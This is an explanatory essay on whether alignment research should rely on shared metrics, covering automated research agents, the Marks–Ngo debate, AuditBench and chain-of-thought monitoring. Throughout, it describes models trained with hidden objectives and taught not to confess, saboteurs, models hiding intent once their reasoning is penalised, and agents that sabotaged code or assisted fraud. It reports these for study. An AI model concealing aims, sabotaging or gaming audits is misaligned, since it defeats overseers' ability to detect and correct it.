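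The third experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

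This 65 percent is weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiments because it is the highest of more than 50 results on the audit where the agent was trying to improve its score, and the study reports no test that played no part in the search. The study also does not say that anyone chose the released model by its score on this audit. The difference between the two models could therefore be larger than seven points on a new test.

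Anthropic describes the agent's training data as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure. That claim can apply only to the ten failures in the audit, because production training also has to cover behaviour the audit doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

### A community effect or one agent's search

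The two studies give more reason to worry about narrow metrics than about shared metrics in general. A research area where reviewers expect results on one standard benchmark resembles the single-benchmark teams, whose winning methods were of little use elsewhere, while one that requires improvement on several varied tests is closer to the teams whose methods carried over. But most human fields lack the other safeguards, such as a hidden benchmark for every problem and a monitor that reads all the code.

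Neither study isolates a field-level effect. One agent that tries 150 methods on a single benchmark could arrive at a narrow trick without seeing another agent's work. Measuring what the community adds requires comparing teams that share results with teams that don't. Chen and colleagues made this comparison once, for sycophancy. After 150 methods, the team with a forum had closed 23.3 percent of the gap, compared with 17.1 percent for the team without one. Repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than this, so the forum may have made no difference.

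They also compared only the score that the agents were trying to raise. If sharing results raised that score by six points without making models safer under the Petri audit, the gain would be a small field-level Goodhart effect. If the audit results improved too, sharing would have helped the research.

The complete record of methods allows a more direct test. Researchers could run all the scored methods, including those that no other agent copied, on the hidden benchmarks and under Petri. They could then check whether the score predicts these results less well for methods from late in a run than for early ones, as a field-level effect would imply. They would have to correct for late methods having more similar scores, which weakens a correlation even when the metric is as good as before.

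## The dispute over whether alignment research should have shared progress metrics

Anthropic gave the automated teams scores to compete on, but human alignment researchers have no number that most of them accept as a measure of progress, and they disagree about whether they should want one. In August 2025 Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who had objected to Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, proposed one for alignment auditing in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Alignment auditing means investigating an AI system for concerning behaviour, goals or tendencies. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the proposal would steer people away from what alignment research should be contributing.

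### Marks's case

Marks compares alignment with other branches of machine learning. Architecture researchers try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Efficiency researchers measure speed, and those who develop reinforcement learning algorithms try to raise the average reward in standard environments. Marks grants that people could game these numbers but thinks this hardly matters in practice. One reason may be that each number is close to the researchers' goal. Efficiency researchers want faster programs, whereas finding a planted problem in a test model is only a sign that a tool might find a real one.

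Marks lists four problems with having no shared progress metric. One is that the field is hard to grow, because experienced researchers can't tell newcomers clearly what the work consists of. This is plausible, though he gives no figures on how many people it puts off.

It is also hard to tell which lines of research are succeeding. Marks asks, for example, whether interpretability and debate between AI systems are promising ways to supervise those systems. His metric could rank interpretability tools against other auditing tools, but it couldn't rank any of them against debate, which isn't an auditing tool. A metric for one branch of alignment therefore doesn't help with the larger question of how to divide money between branches.

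Another complaint is that researchers defer to a small group of thought leaders, who may be wrong and don't all agree. A shared test would reduce the leaders' influence over individual projects, but it would also give a good deal of influence to the team that builds it, because that team decides which kinds of misalignment count.

Finally, Marks says that by default a project gets about one bit of feedback, which is how well people receive the paper. A score would let researchers see halfway through whether a method was working.

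### Auditing success as a score

The proposal builds on auditing games. Anthropic had trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of people to find it. A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI auditors can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the game with different tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such auditors, one of which found seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models. Repeated games give each tool a score:

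value of a tool = auditor's success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Marks suggests that an auditing researcher's job is to raise this score on a standard suite of test models. He applies this to model diffing, which looks for differences between two versions of a model. Under his proposal, researchers would give a diffing technique to an auditor and see whether the auditor more often discovers, for example, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned. They might otherwise apply the technique to some models and check whether the results look right.

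Marks cautions that in 2025 there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, so his team had to use it both to develop the auditor and to evaluate it, which he calls "a massive no-no". The problem is worse than usual in auditing because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis. A researcher who knows that the test model sabotages the training of its successor may unintentionally write instructions that nudge the auditor towards looking for sabotage.

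He also warns that researchers could end up with tools that work only on model organisms, the field's name for models deliberately trained to misbehave. He therefore wants tests based on problems that arose by accident, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. However, nobody knows every problem in a real model, so these tests can show that an auditor's findings are correct but not that they are complete.

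He concludes only that auditing success "has the right shape to be a progress metric". Whether it becomes a good one depends on test models that did not exist when he wrote.

### Ngo's objection

Ngo argues that great science comes from new models and concepts, which nobody can compare quantitatively with the old ones. For example, predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory. On this view, alignment is such a problem because machine learning researchers pursue numbers without developing deep explanations of how artificial minds work.

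Ngo then disputes the problems on Marks's list. He argues that newcomers should be unsure what to work on because the field is confusing, and that more confidence would make them less likely to find the truth. He considers disagreement about research bets appropriate given what the field knows, and says that difficulty entering a field may be a sign that it is moving fast. He also says that experiments provide a huge amount of feedback, whatever colleagues think of the paper. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, instead of optimizing proxies that someone else designed.

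Marks answers that solving a problem no one else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, and gives the atomic bomb as an example. He accepts that bad metrics are worse than none, and that a change of paradigm can make a well-chosen problem irrelevant. But the second risk applies to any concrete problem, whether or not it has a score. He says he never called for metrics in general, only for one he had thought about for a long time, so he wants critics to explain what is wrong with auditing success as a metric.

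He is right that Ngo's replies say little about auditing. But adding a score to a concrete problem lets reviewers reward partial progress. Instead of judging only whether a team decoded a message, they can reward a gain of two points, and a community can select on gains of that size hundreds of times. The distortions described in earlier sections require this kind of repeated ranking. Marks counts it as an advantage that the metric would reveal fine-grained progress over many years, but this would also give selection time to produce those distortions.

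Both men accept that a bad metric is worse than none, but whether this is true depends on what researchers would otherwise use. In the earlier example with 100 methods and a true gain that varies by 2 points, the winner on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.58 with the target had an expected true gain of 2.9 points. If experienced researchers chose instead, and their judgement had a correlation of 0.7 with the target, their favourite would have an expected true gain of 3.5 points, so replacing them with the benchmark would do harm. If the correlation were only 0.4, their favourite's expected gain would be 2.0 points, and the benchmark would be an improvement. When the errors of the judges and the benchmark are independent, using both is better still. Combining even the weaker judges with the benchmark in the best proportion raises the expected gain from 2.9 to 3.2 points.

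So the harm comes mainly from a metric that replaces better judgement, or from one whose errors grow as methods get worse. Ngo believes great researchers can tell how good their own research is. Marks is less willing to rely on that, and neither offers a measurement of how well researchers judge their own work. The calculation also covers only methods that people can rank on one scale, so it can't settle what happens to an idea like relativity, which would have had no score.

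### What Roger and Greenblatt added

Two researchers more sympathetic to the proposal raised objections closer to the kind Marks had asked for. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the unlearning study with Deeb, thought that building good test models was the hard and valuable part, and that the AI auditor mattered much less. He expected most tools to succeed nearly always or almost never on a given test model. If so, a tool that raises an auditor's success rate from 50 to 60 percent is less interesting than one that obviously solves a kind of case nothing else could. He thought capabilities work was different because progress there often comes from combining small improvements, and a gain on one benchmark usually comes with gains on others.

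Marks agreed about the test models. The model in the original auditing game had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, although he thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months. But he maintained that only AI auditors make the games repeatable enough to serve as a progress metric.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried mainly that the test models would not resemble the cases he found most concerning. Current systems are bad at hiding secret aims, so an auditor can often uncover those aims by talking to the systems in many different ways. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems he fears. He also pointed out that a tool might help an AI auditor a great deal by saving it effort but hardly help a human, who could just try harder.

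### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which Marks co-authored, provided most of what the proposal had lacked. The team trained 56 test models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The team then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate discreet answers or by using a stronger method, KTO, that also penalizes confessions.

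The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the test model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each test model with each of 13 sets of tools, or about 11,600 times in all.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
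|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the test model continues a plain text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the test model's answer. "Scaffolded" means that a helper model generates many varied inputs for the technique. Without scaffolding, none of the three techniques improved on ordinary chat.

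These results partly support Marks's position over Roger's. Some tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone didn't help the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Two-thirds of the auditors that had text completion never used it. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to misbehaviour it didn't have, and the auditor then wasted time on false leads. Researchers who tested the tools only in isolation would have missed this. But the metric therefore partly measures how well Claude Haiku 4.5 handles tools, so a ranking based on that auditor could change with the next one. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as agents improve.

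Some evidence also supports Roger's expectation. In one version of the model opposed to AI regulation, the auditor found the problem in 1 of 16 runs unaided and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling. An average over 56 models hides such cases, so a field that selected tools by their averages could discard useful ones. Petri lowered the overall success rate, but it increased the number of runs in which the auditor recognised a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, from 17 of 64 to 41. On a model that withholds information to protect animals, it reduced successes from 60 to 37. If every run had these average chances of success, one audit with Petri and one without would catch the deferential model about 74 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for two audits without Petri.

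Marks wanted feedback for projects in progress, but running the full evaluation for every design decision was impractical. The team instead tuned its tools on less demanding tests of whether a tool's output was informative, which is a proxy for the metric. It set aside 12 of the 56 models for tuning. The separation isn't complete, because the counts out of 64 cover all four versions of each behaviour, including some of those 12, and so does the case study in which sparse autoencoders helped the auditor. This overlap probably didn't produce the main result. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6 percent on document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 82.6 percent on those with KTO, and the team hadn't used any of these models for tuning.

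The test models' training had a much larger effect. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent on document-trained models with the milder training but 22.2 percent on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the latter, no tool raised the auditor's success rate by more than 2.1 points. A suite made only of the easier type would have shown a lot of progress that doesn't carry over to the harder one. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* raised this concern when it noted that, with only a handful of test models, no one could tell a general tool from one that suited a particular model.

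### From test suite to leaderboard

Other researchers soon began using the suite as Marks had hoped. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of hidden preferences, adopted the suite's auditor as a standard tool. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported a new best score. They trained a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, on many models with known implanted behaviours, so that it makes other models derived from the same base describe their own implanted behaviours. With this adapter, the auditor succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool.

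That six-point lead is uncertain. *AuditBench* itself reports 58.0 percent for its best tool, which would reduce the lead to one point if the two evaluations are comparable. With 896 runs per tool, the difference between two success rates can have a standard error of up to 2.4 points from chance variation between runs. Later researchers could easily copy a method because of such a lead.

Experiments with the adapter also test Marks's worry about tools that work only on artificial models. Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on two behaviours from the suite. When they added the behaviour after training the adapter, models described it in 22 and 26 percent of answers. When the behaviour was already in the model they trained the adapter on, the figures fell to 8 and 10 percent. A developer worried about a flaw in its own base model would be in the second situation. But the adapter did carry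 over to test models from other projects. It correctly described a covert attack in seven of nine models that had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests, even though its training had included nothing encrypted.

The quality of the test models remains the main weakness, as Roger and Greenblatt had expected. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small test models using seven training techniques. The technique strongly affected how easily interpretability tools found the hidden behaviour, even after controlling for how strongly each model showed it. Models that acquired the behaviour through more realistic training were often harder to interpret. Current test models may therefore make these tools look better than they are.

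Test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of the models from that project and found that the logit lens tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' accuracy on the MMLU exam. A poor score may therefore mean that training damaged the test model, not that the tool is bad. Damage to a model lowers the score and unusual readability raises it, and the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

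### Does a shared metric narrow the field?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, John Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He had hoped that the field would settle on a productive paradigm, but writes that this hope is "basically dead". In his account, researchers who try the hard problems can't find a way to start and return to easier ones, and the easier work then gets more attention.

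If Wentworth is right, a shared metric could make things worse by further rewarding work on problems that are already easy to make progress on. A test suite can include only behaviours that its builders know how to describe and plant. But Wentworth was describing a field that, by Marks's account a few months later, had no agreed progress metric, so researchers can evidently crowd onto the same problems without one. Hiring could also cause this crowding if AI companies prefer good engineers, who like problems on which they can make immediate progress.

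Bernard Koch and David Peterson made a related argument about machine learning as a whole in a 2024 history of AI research. They describe how an intervention by the US government in the 1980s led researchers to judge their work by benchmarks. This clarified what researchers were supposed to do, brought in talent quickly and gave clear signals of progress, which is close to what Marks wants. It also produced a monoculture in which researchers had little incentive to explore anything but larger deep learning models.

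One can read the same history as a defence of benchmarks, because researchers in the monoculture built systems that earlier, more varied research had failed to build. Critics used to object that neural networks learned only the surface of language, but the networks kept improving. People who call most current alignment work superficial could be making the same mistake. However, capability research has a check outside its benchmarks, because customers stop paying for a model that does well on tests but is useless. If alignment researchers all used similar auditing tools, they could miss a model's hidden goal for years without any loss of customers to alert them.

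AuditBench doesn't yet show research narrowing. It compared very different kinds of tool, and its best results came from generating many varied prompts, not from the interpretability methods that many of its likely users study. But its ranking could lead to narrowing if funders concluded that interpretability is a poor investment because prompting works better on these 56 models. They would then be cutting the work that might matter most for the systems Greenblatt has in mind, which don't reveal their aims in conversation. Anthropic's automated teams converged on a few types of method while competing on a score, which suggests that such a shift could be quick.

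### Missing feedback and correlated evidence

A different criticism comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to align their successors. The plan ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is honest. Most of the argument also applies to human researchers.

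The dispute begins with a measurement problem. Researchers can't safely test a powerful system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they have to judge how much they can infer about it from honesty tests and other proxies. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed.

After review, a larger share of the remaining errors are the kinds that reviewers are worst at catching. Suppose that half of the errors in a field's papers are obvious and half are subtle, and that reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious ones but only 20 percent of the subtle ones. Subtle errors then make up 89 percent of those that remain. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect to be worse for AI agents trained to win human approval. They also note that a flaw in a metric spreads to all research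 that optimizes the metric.

The evidence is also correlated. They imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system isn't scheming, but that all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 50 percent before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the system is honest, and has a 50 percent chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers' results are independent, ten reassuring papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not the system is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9 percent, and a thousand more reassuring papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9 percent.

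A standard test suite makes this kind of dependence more likely. The main results in *AuditBench* come from similarly trained versions of a single language model, with 14 behaviours and one family of auditors. Its 56 models are therefore far from 56 independent pieces of evidence about the systems a company will release in two years. If every auditing paper reports results on these models, anything unrealistic about them will affect all the papers.

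In most sciences, repeated attempts eventually expose such errors. Physicists gave up the idea of the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

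This is as much a problem for Ngo as for Marks. Ngo would replace the metric with the judgement of good researchers who learn from reality, but according to Bowkis and colleagues, that judgement is unreliable on these questions and evidence from reality may come too late. Their argument is therefore a reason to be less confident in any conclusion about advanced systems, however researchers reach it, rather than a reason to have no metrics.

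### Can visible failures correct a metric?

Some misalignment can be observed in present systems, so the premise that alignment can't be observed is too strong for them. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because models state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Such cases can expose a bad metric, for example if a model passes the standard audit and then helps with a fraud.

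In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith also gives some grounds for optimism. He thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. The auditing metric has a short history, but it fits this view. Marks published his proposal when there was one good test model. Within about seven months there were 56, and before the end of 2026 other researchers had shown that the way people train such models can distort the results.

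Researchers can also test tools on problems that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When they updated 5 percent of the parameters, the model showed this behaviour at 64 percent of the level it reached after unrestricted training. The result was zero percent for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out in anger, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an ordinary one. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other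 methods in a realistic audit, so its place in Marks's ranking is unknown.

All of these corrections rely on someone already knowing about the failure. So does a more realistic trial by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Random guessing had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result supports using such audits against open sabotage but doesn't test the harder case of concealed sabotage.

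Visible failures will therefore keep a metric accurate for the kinds of misalignment that produce them. Whether it stays accurate for other kinds depends largely on how models' ability to hide problems develops. If models are clumsy when they first try to conceal their aims, some will slip up and researchers can revise their tests. But if models become good at concealment with little warning, auditors would find fewer problems and developers would take that as success, so the metric could look most reliable just when it stops working.

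How quickly researchers correct a flawed metric also matters. The correction in sparse autoencoder research took about 16 months, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. If an auditing metric stayed flawed for that long, those models would all pass the audit. That is tolerable if the worst consequence is flattery, but much less so if one of the models is a capable saboteur.

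## Ways to keep a shared metric informative

Testing a method on new questions removes the luck due to sampling noise from its score, but not the error specific to the metric. Both errors matter just as much if reviewers keep accepting whichever method ranks first. Sampling noise, metric-specific error and the selection process therefore need different remedies.

### Fresh questions, repeated runs and written plans

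In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that the field should rely less on fixed public benchmarks and more on competitions, in which many independent teams attempt a new task before a deadline. All of them work or have worked at Kaggle, which runs such competitions. They accept the evidence that years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet. Their main worry is leakage, where a model has information about the test that it should not have, for example because the questions were in its training data. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over a network.

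The strictest competitions use data that did not exist when the teams entered. For the Konwinski Prize, organisers freeze the submitted models for three months and then test them on software problems that programmers reported during that time. In another contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions before any laboratory had determined them.

For alignment auditing, organisers could similarly collect every team's tools before training a test model with a new hidden behaviour. Sycophancy is harder to test this way because someone has to judge whether each new answer is flattering, and a biased judge will be just as biased about conversations collected after the deadline.

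Competitions can also leak answers. In a contest to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels and left the timestamps unchanged, so competitors could infer the labels from the file metadata. Sculley and colleagues think that thousands of competitors expose such mistakes quickly, but a safety contest might attract only ten teams. Their argument also rests mostly on examples, and they do not compare how well competitions and ordinary benchmarks predict later performance.

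Training each method with several random seeds also removes some of the luck. In the example with 100 methods, suppose half of the noise variance comes from the seed. Averaging four seeds per method raises the winner's expected true gain from 2.9 to 3.1 points, but it takes 400 training runs. If the field has compute for only 100 runs, it can test 25 methods four times each, and the expected gain falls to 2.4 points. It is usually better to run every method once, rerun the few leaders with new seeds and new questions, and report only the second set of scores.

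If a group must commit in writing to one combination of instructions for the model and the judge before scoring, it can't try many and report only the luckiest. Anthropic's automated researchers followed a similar rule and described each method before they saw its result. The rule does not help with selection between groups, because if forty groups each register one equally good method, the luckiest one will still score highest.

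### Several measures of the same failure

Even without any luck, the winner in the example would have an expected true gain of only 3.5 points, because the metric-specific part remains. Averaging several benchmarks can reduce that part too, if their weaknesses differ. The table gives the results for 100 methods when each benchmark has the same noise as the original one:

| Score used to choose the winner | Expected true gain |
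|---|---|
| One benchmark | 2.9 |
| Average of four with the same weakness | 3.3 |
| Average of four that share half of their metric-specific variance | 3.7 |
| Average of four with unrelated weaknesses | 4.1 |

Four benchmarks with the same weakness are no more informative than one benchmark with four times as many questions, so it matters how differently people build them. For example, a benchmark in which people rate long conversations should expose a model that contradicts everybody.

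The best evidence for requiring methods to improve several benchmarks at once comes from Anthropic's automated teams, whose methods carried over to other tests only under that requirement. The remedy fails when the benchmarks share an AI judge with a consistent bias, or when all of them reward refusal. Many benchmarks also share the weakness that their scores correlate with general capability. Authors can report this correlation for each benchmark, but readers also need to know how much the method itself changed the model's capability.

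### Retiring a benchmark

A benchmark becomes much less useful for ranking methods once most of them do well on it. Suppose a new method halves the rate of sycophantic answers on a test with 500 questions. If the rate falls from 40 to 20 percent, the difference is about seven standard errors. If it falls from 2 to 1 percent, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Researchers who keep ranking methods by such a test are mostly selecting for luck and for whatever tricks gain the last few points.

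Contamination is another reason to retire a test. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, is increasingly contaminated. It cites flawed tests and leakage into training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. But OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so the decision would be more credible if it came from an organisation with no model in the ranking, or if the test's makers had published the conditions for retirement in advance.

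An old safety benchmark can still help detect problems after it stops being useful for ranking models. If nearly every model passes and a new one fails 10 percent of the questions, its developer should find out why.

### Why a reserved measure wears out

Suppose the field keeps one measure out of all tuning, such as a set of long conversations that people rate. Its first result is free of selection because nobody has chosen a method for doing well on it. But suppose ten finalists of equal merit are then scored on it and the field adopts the top scorer. If the reserved measure has the same noise and metric-specific variance as the benchmark, the winner will score about 4.4 points above the average finalist without being any better. Later groups will build on that winner and inherit the metric-specific share of its advantage.

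New conversations of the same kind remove the luck from later results but leave that inherited share in place. Researchers also learn what the reserved measure rewards, even if they never see its questions. A measure whose results never affected any choice would stay fresh forever, but it would be useless. A field can only make a measure it uses last longer, for instance by consulting it rarely or by releasing as little information as the Ladder does.

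The hidden benchmarks in the August study of automated researchers lost their independence in this way once they were used to help choose the methods for the audit. Petri also lost its independence once agents competed on its ratings.

### A developer's reserved signal

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and a monitor that reads this chain of thought can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that when training penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued but the model hid its intent. The company therefore advised developers not to put strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought.

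OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning. One guideline, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The graders can still reward or penalise what the model does, while monitors read reasoning that has not been trained to look good.

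Developers have found it difficult to avoid grading chains of thought. OpenAI already had a policy against it when an automated check found that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well monitors could read the models, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident at Anthropic, in which a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed for a long time.

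The signal can also weaken even when graders don't see it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey G. Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's training process using two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models did more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

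OpenAI's rule protects against an effect within a single model, but selection between models can still make their reasoning less informative. If a company trains ten models and releases the one with the least alarming reasoning, and other companies copy its recipe, the field is selecting for reasoning that looks harmless, even though no grader read it during training.

### Changing what people publish and fund

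Other remedies keep the metric unchanged but change how the field uses it. Publishing negative results helps readers discount the winning score. Readers cannot calculate how much of a single score of 8.7 points is luck. With all 100 scores and some repeated runs, they can estimate how much of the spread is noise, but they need a different measure to identify the metric-specific part.

Careless work also has less of an advantage when journals publish negative results and give them the same credit as positive ones. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, this would shrink the most careless laboratories' lead in publications from ninefold to 1.6-fold. They would keep some advantage because they would still finish more studies.

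The later simulation of open science and funding lotteries, which built on that model, supports the same conclusion. Publishing more negative results and improving peer review reduced false findings in the literature, but did less to improve laboratories' methods unless funders also rewarded rigour. A modified lottery, which draws at random among proposals that pass a threshold for sound methods, worked well, especially when combined with those reforms. The threshold is essential, but to apply it funders must recognise rigour in a proposal, which they may also judge by a proxy. The Health Research Council of New Zealand already awards some grants by lottery. Testing the simulation's prediction would require tracking the quality of the winners' methods for years.

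A field could also choose at random among its best-scoring methods. In the ordinary example, a random choice from the top ten of 100 has an expected true gain of 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the winner. In the harmful example, where the highest scores go to methods that damage honest conversation, choosing at random reduces the expected loss from 1.4 points to 1.0. Random choice therefore gives up 0.9 points in the ordinary case to save 0.4 in the harmful one, and the field would do better to find out which of the two situations it is in.

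For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and planned method before the study is run, and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles in 2021 and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary articles. Part of this gap may exist because researchers use registered reports for riskier hypotheses and for replications, but it is large enough to suggest that ordinary publication filters out many negative results. In alignment research, the format would prevent reviewers from choosing papers by their scores on the metric. Readers could still copy only the methods that scored best, and the models under study may go out of date during a review lasting several months.

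Money for criticism is better spent on testing popular methods with a different measure, as Deeb and Roger did for unlearning, than on replication. Replication only slowed the decline in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, and repeating a study on the same benchmark can't show whether a gain is specific to that metric. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims.

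### A proposed code for alignment research

That suggestion is part of a code of eight principles that Navaie proposes. The code would require researchers to register their plans, release their materials, report null results, limit their claims to what the evidence supports and record what remains uncertain. Anyone making a major safety claim would have to commission at least one independent and hostile replication. The requirements would be stricter when the stakes are higher. Researchers doing exploratory work would mainly have to label their conjectures and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company uses to justify deployment would have to meet the whole code.

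Navaie also wants alignment researchers to judge systems by their worst cases instead of their averages. A success rate of 99.9 percent would be excellent in most of AI research, but the remaining 0.1 percent could include a catastrophe. A method would fail this standard if it reduced flattery in ordinary conversations but increased it for people in a crisis, even if its average score improved.

Worst cases are much harder to measure, however. A model that answers all 500 sycophancy questions correctly could still fail as often as about once in 170 questions, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions without a failure, and the result covers only questions of that kind. A worst-case score also depends on how hard the testers looked for failures. A group that makes only a weak effort to break its own method will get a better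 score, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. Four papers reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but all four were about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or robustness, where such tests are the subject of the research. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly.

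A second audit, of eight influential papers, supports the point about verification less than Navaie claims. Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every research area, but the paper's table gives averages of 0, 0.75, 1 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The scoring rules may explain the difference, since they can give credit for releasing material that others could use to check the work. Full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty did score zero in all four areas.

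Nobody has yet tested whether the code improves research, and Navaie presents it only as a proposal. Navaie also expects people to game the code, and suggests random spot checks and a lottery to decide which safety claims get independent verification. The lottery is meant to keep laboratories from avoiding checks by presenting strong claims as less important ones. But it covers only the top two of four levels of claim, so this would work only if someone other than the laboratory assigned the level.

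### The price of better tests

Whoever holds a hidden test decides what counts as misaligned behaviour and who may take the test, and may have interests of its own. Kaggle, for example, belongs to Google, which also develops models. When outsiders test a closed model on hidden questions, they usually have to send the questions to the company that built it and trust everyone there not to keep them. Kaggle can avoid this by running submitted models on isolated machines, but companies may be unwilling to hand over their most valuable models.

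Keeping a test's questions secret also makes its flaws harder to find. Turner found the shortcuts in TruthfulQA because he could read the questions. One compromise is to publish half of the test, as FACTS Grounding did. Outsiders can look for flaws in the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the private half was probably trained on the public questions.

Changing the questions regularly makes progress harder to track. If the best sycophancy score rises from 80 to 84 percent between two yearly versions, the new questions may just be easier. The rebuilt ImageNet tests showed how easily difficulty can change between versions. Organisers can run the same older models on both versions, and if those models also gain four points, the field has made no measurable progress. This works only while the older models remain available. Sculley and colleagues would accept the loss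 of reproducibility and treat each result as valid for one point in time. That is reasonable for choosing between this year's methods, but a government that wants to know whether models have become safer over ten years needs some questions that stay the same.

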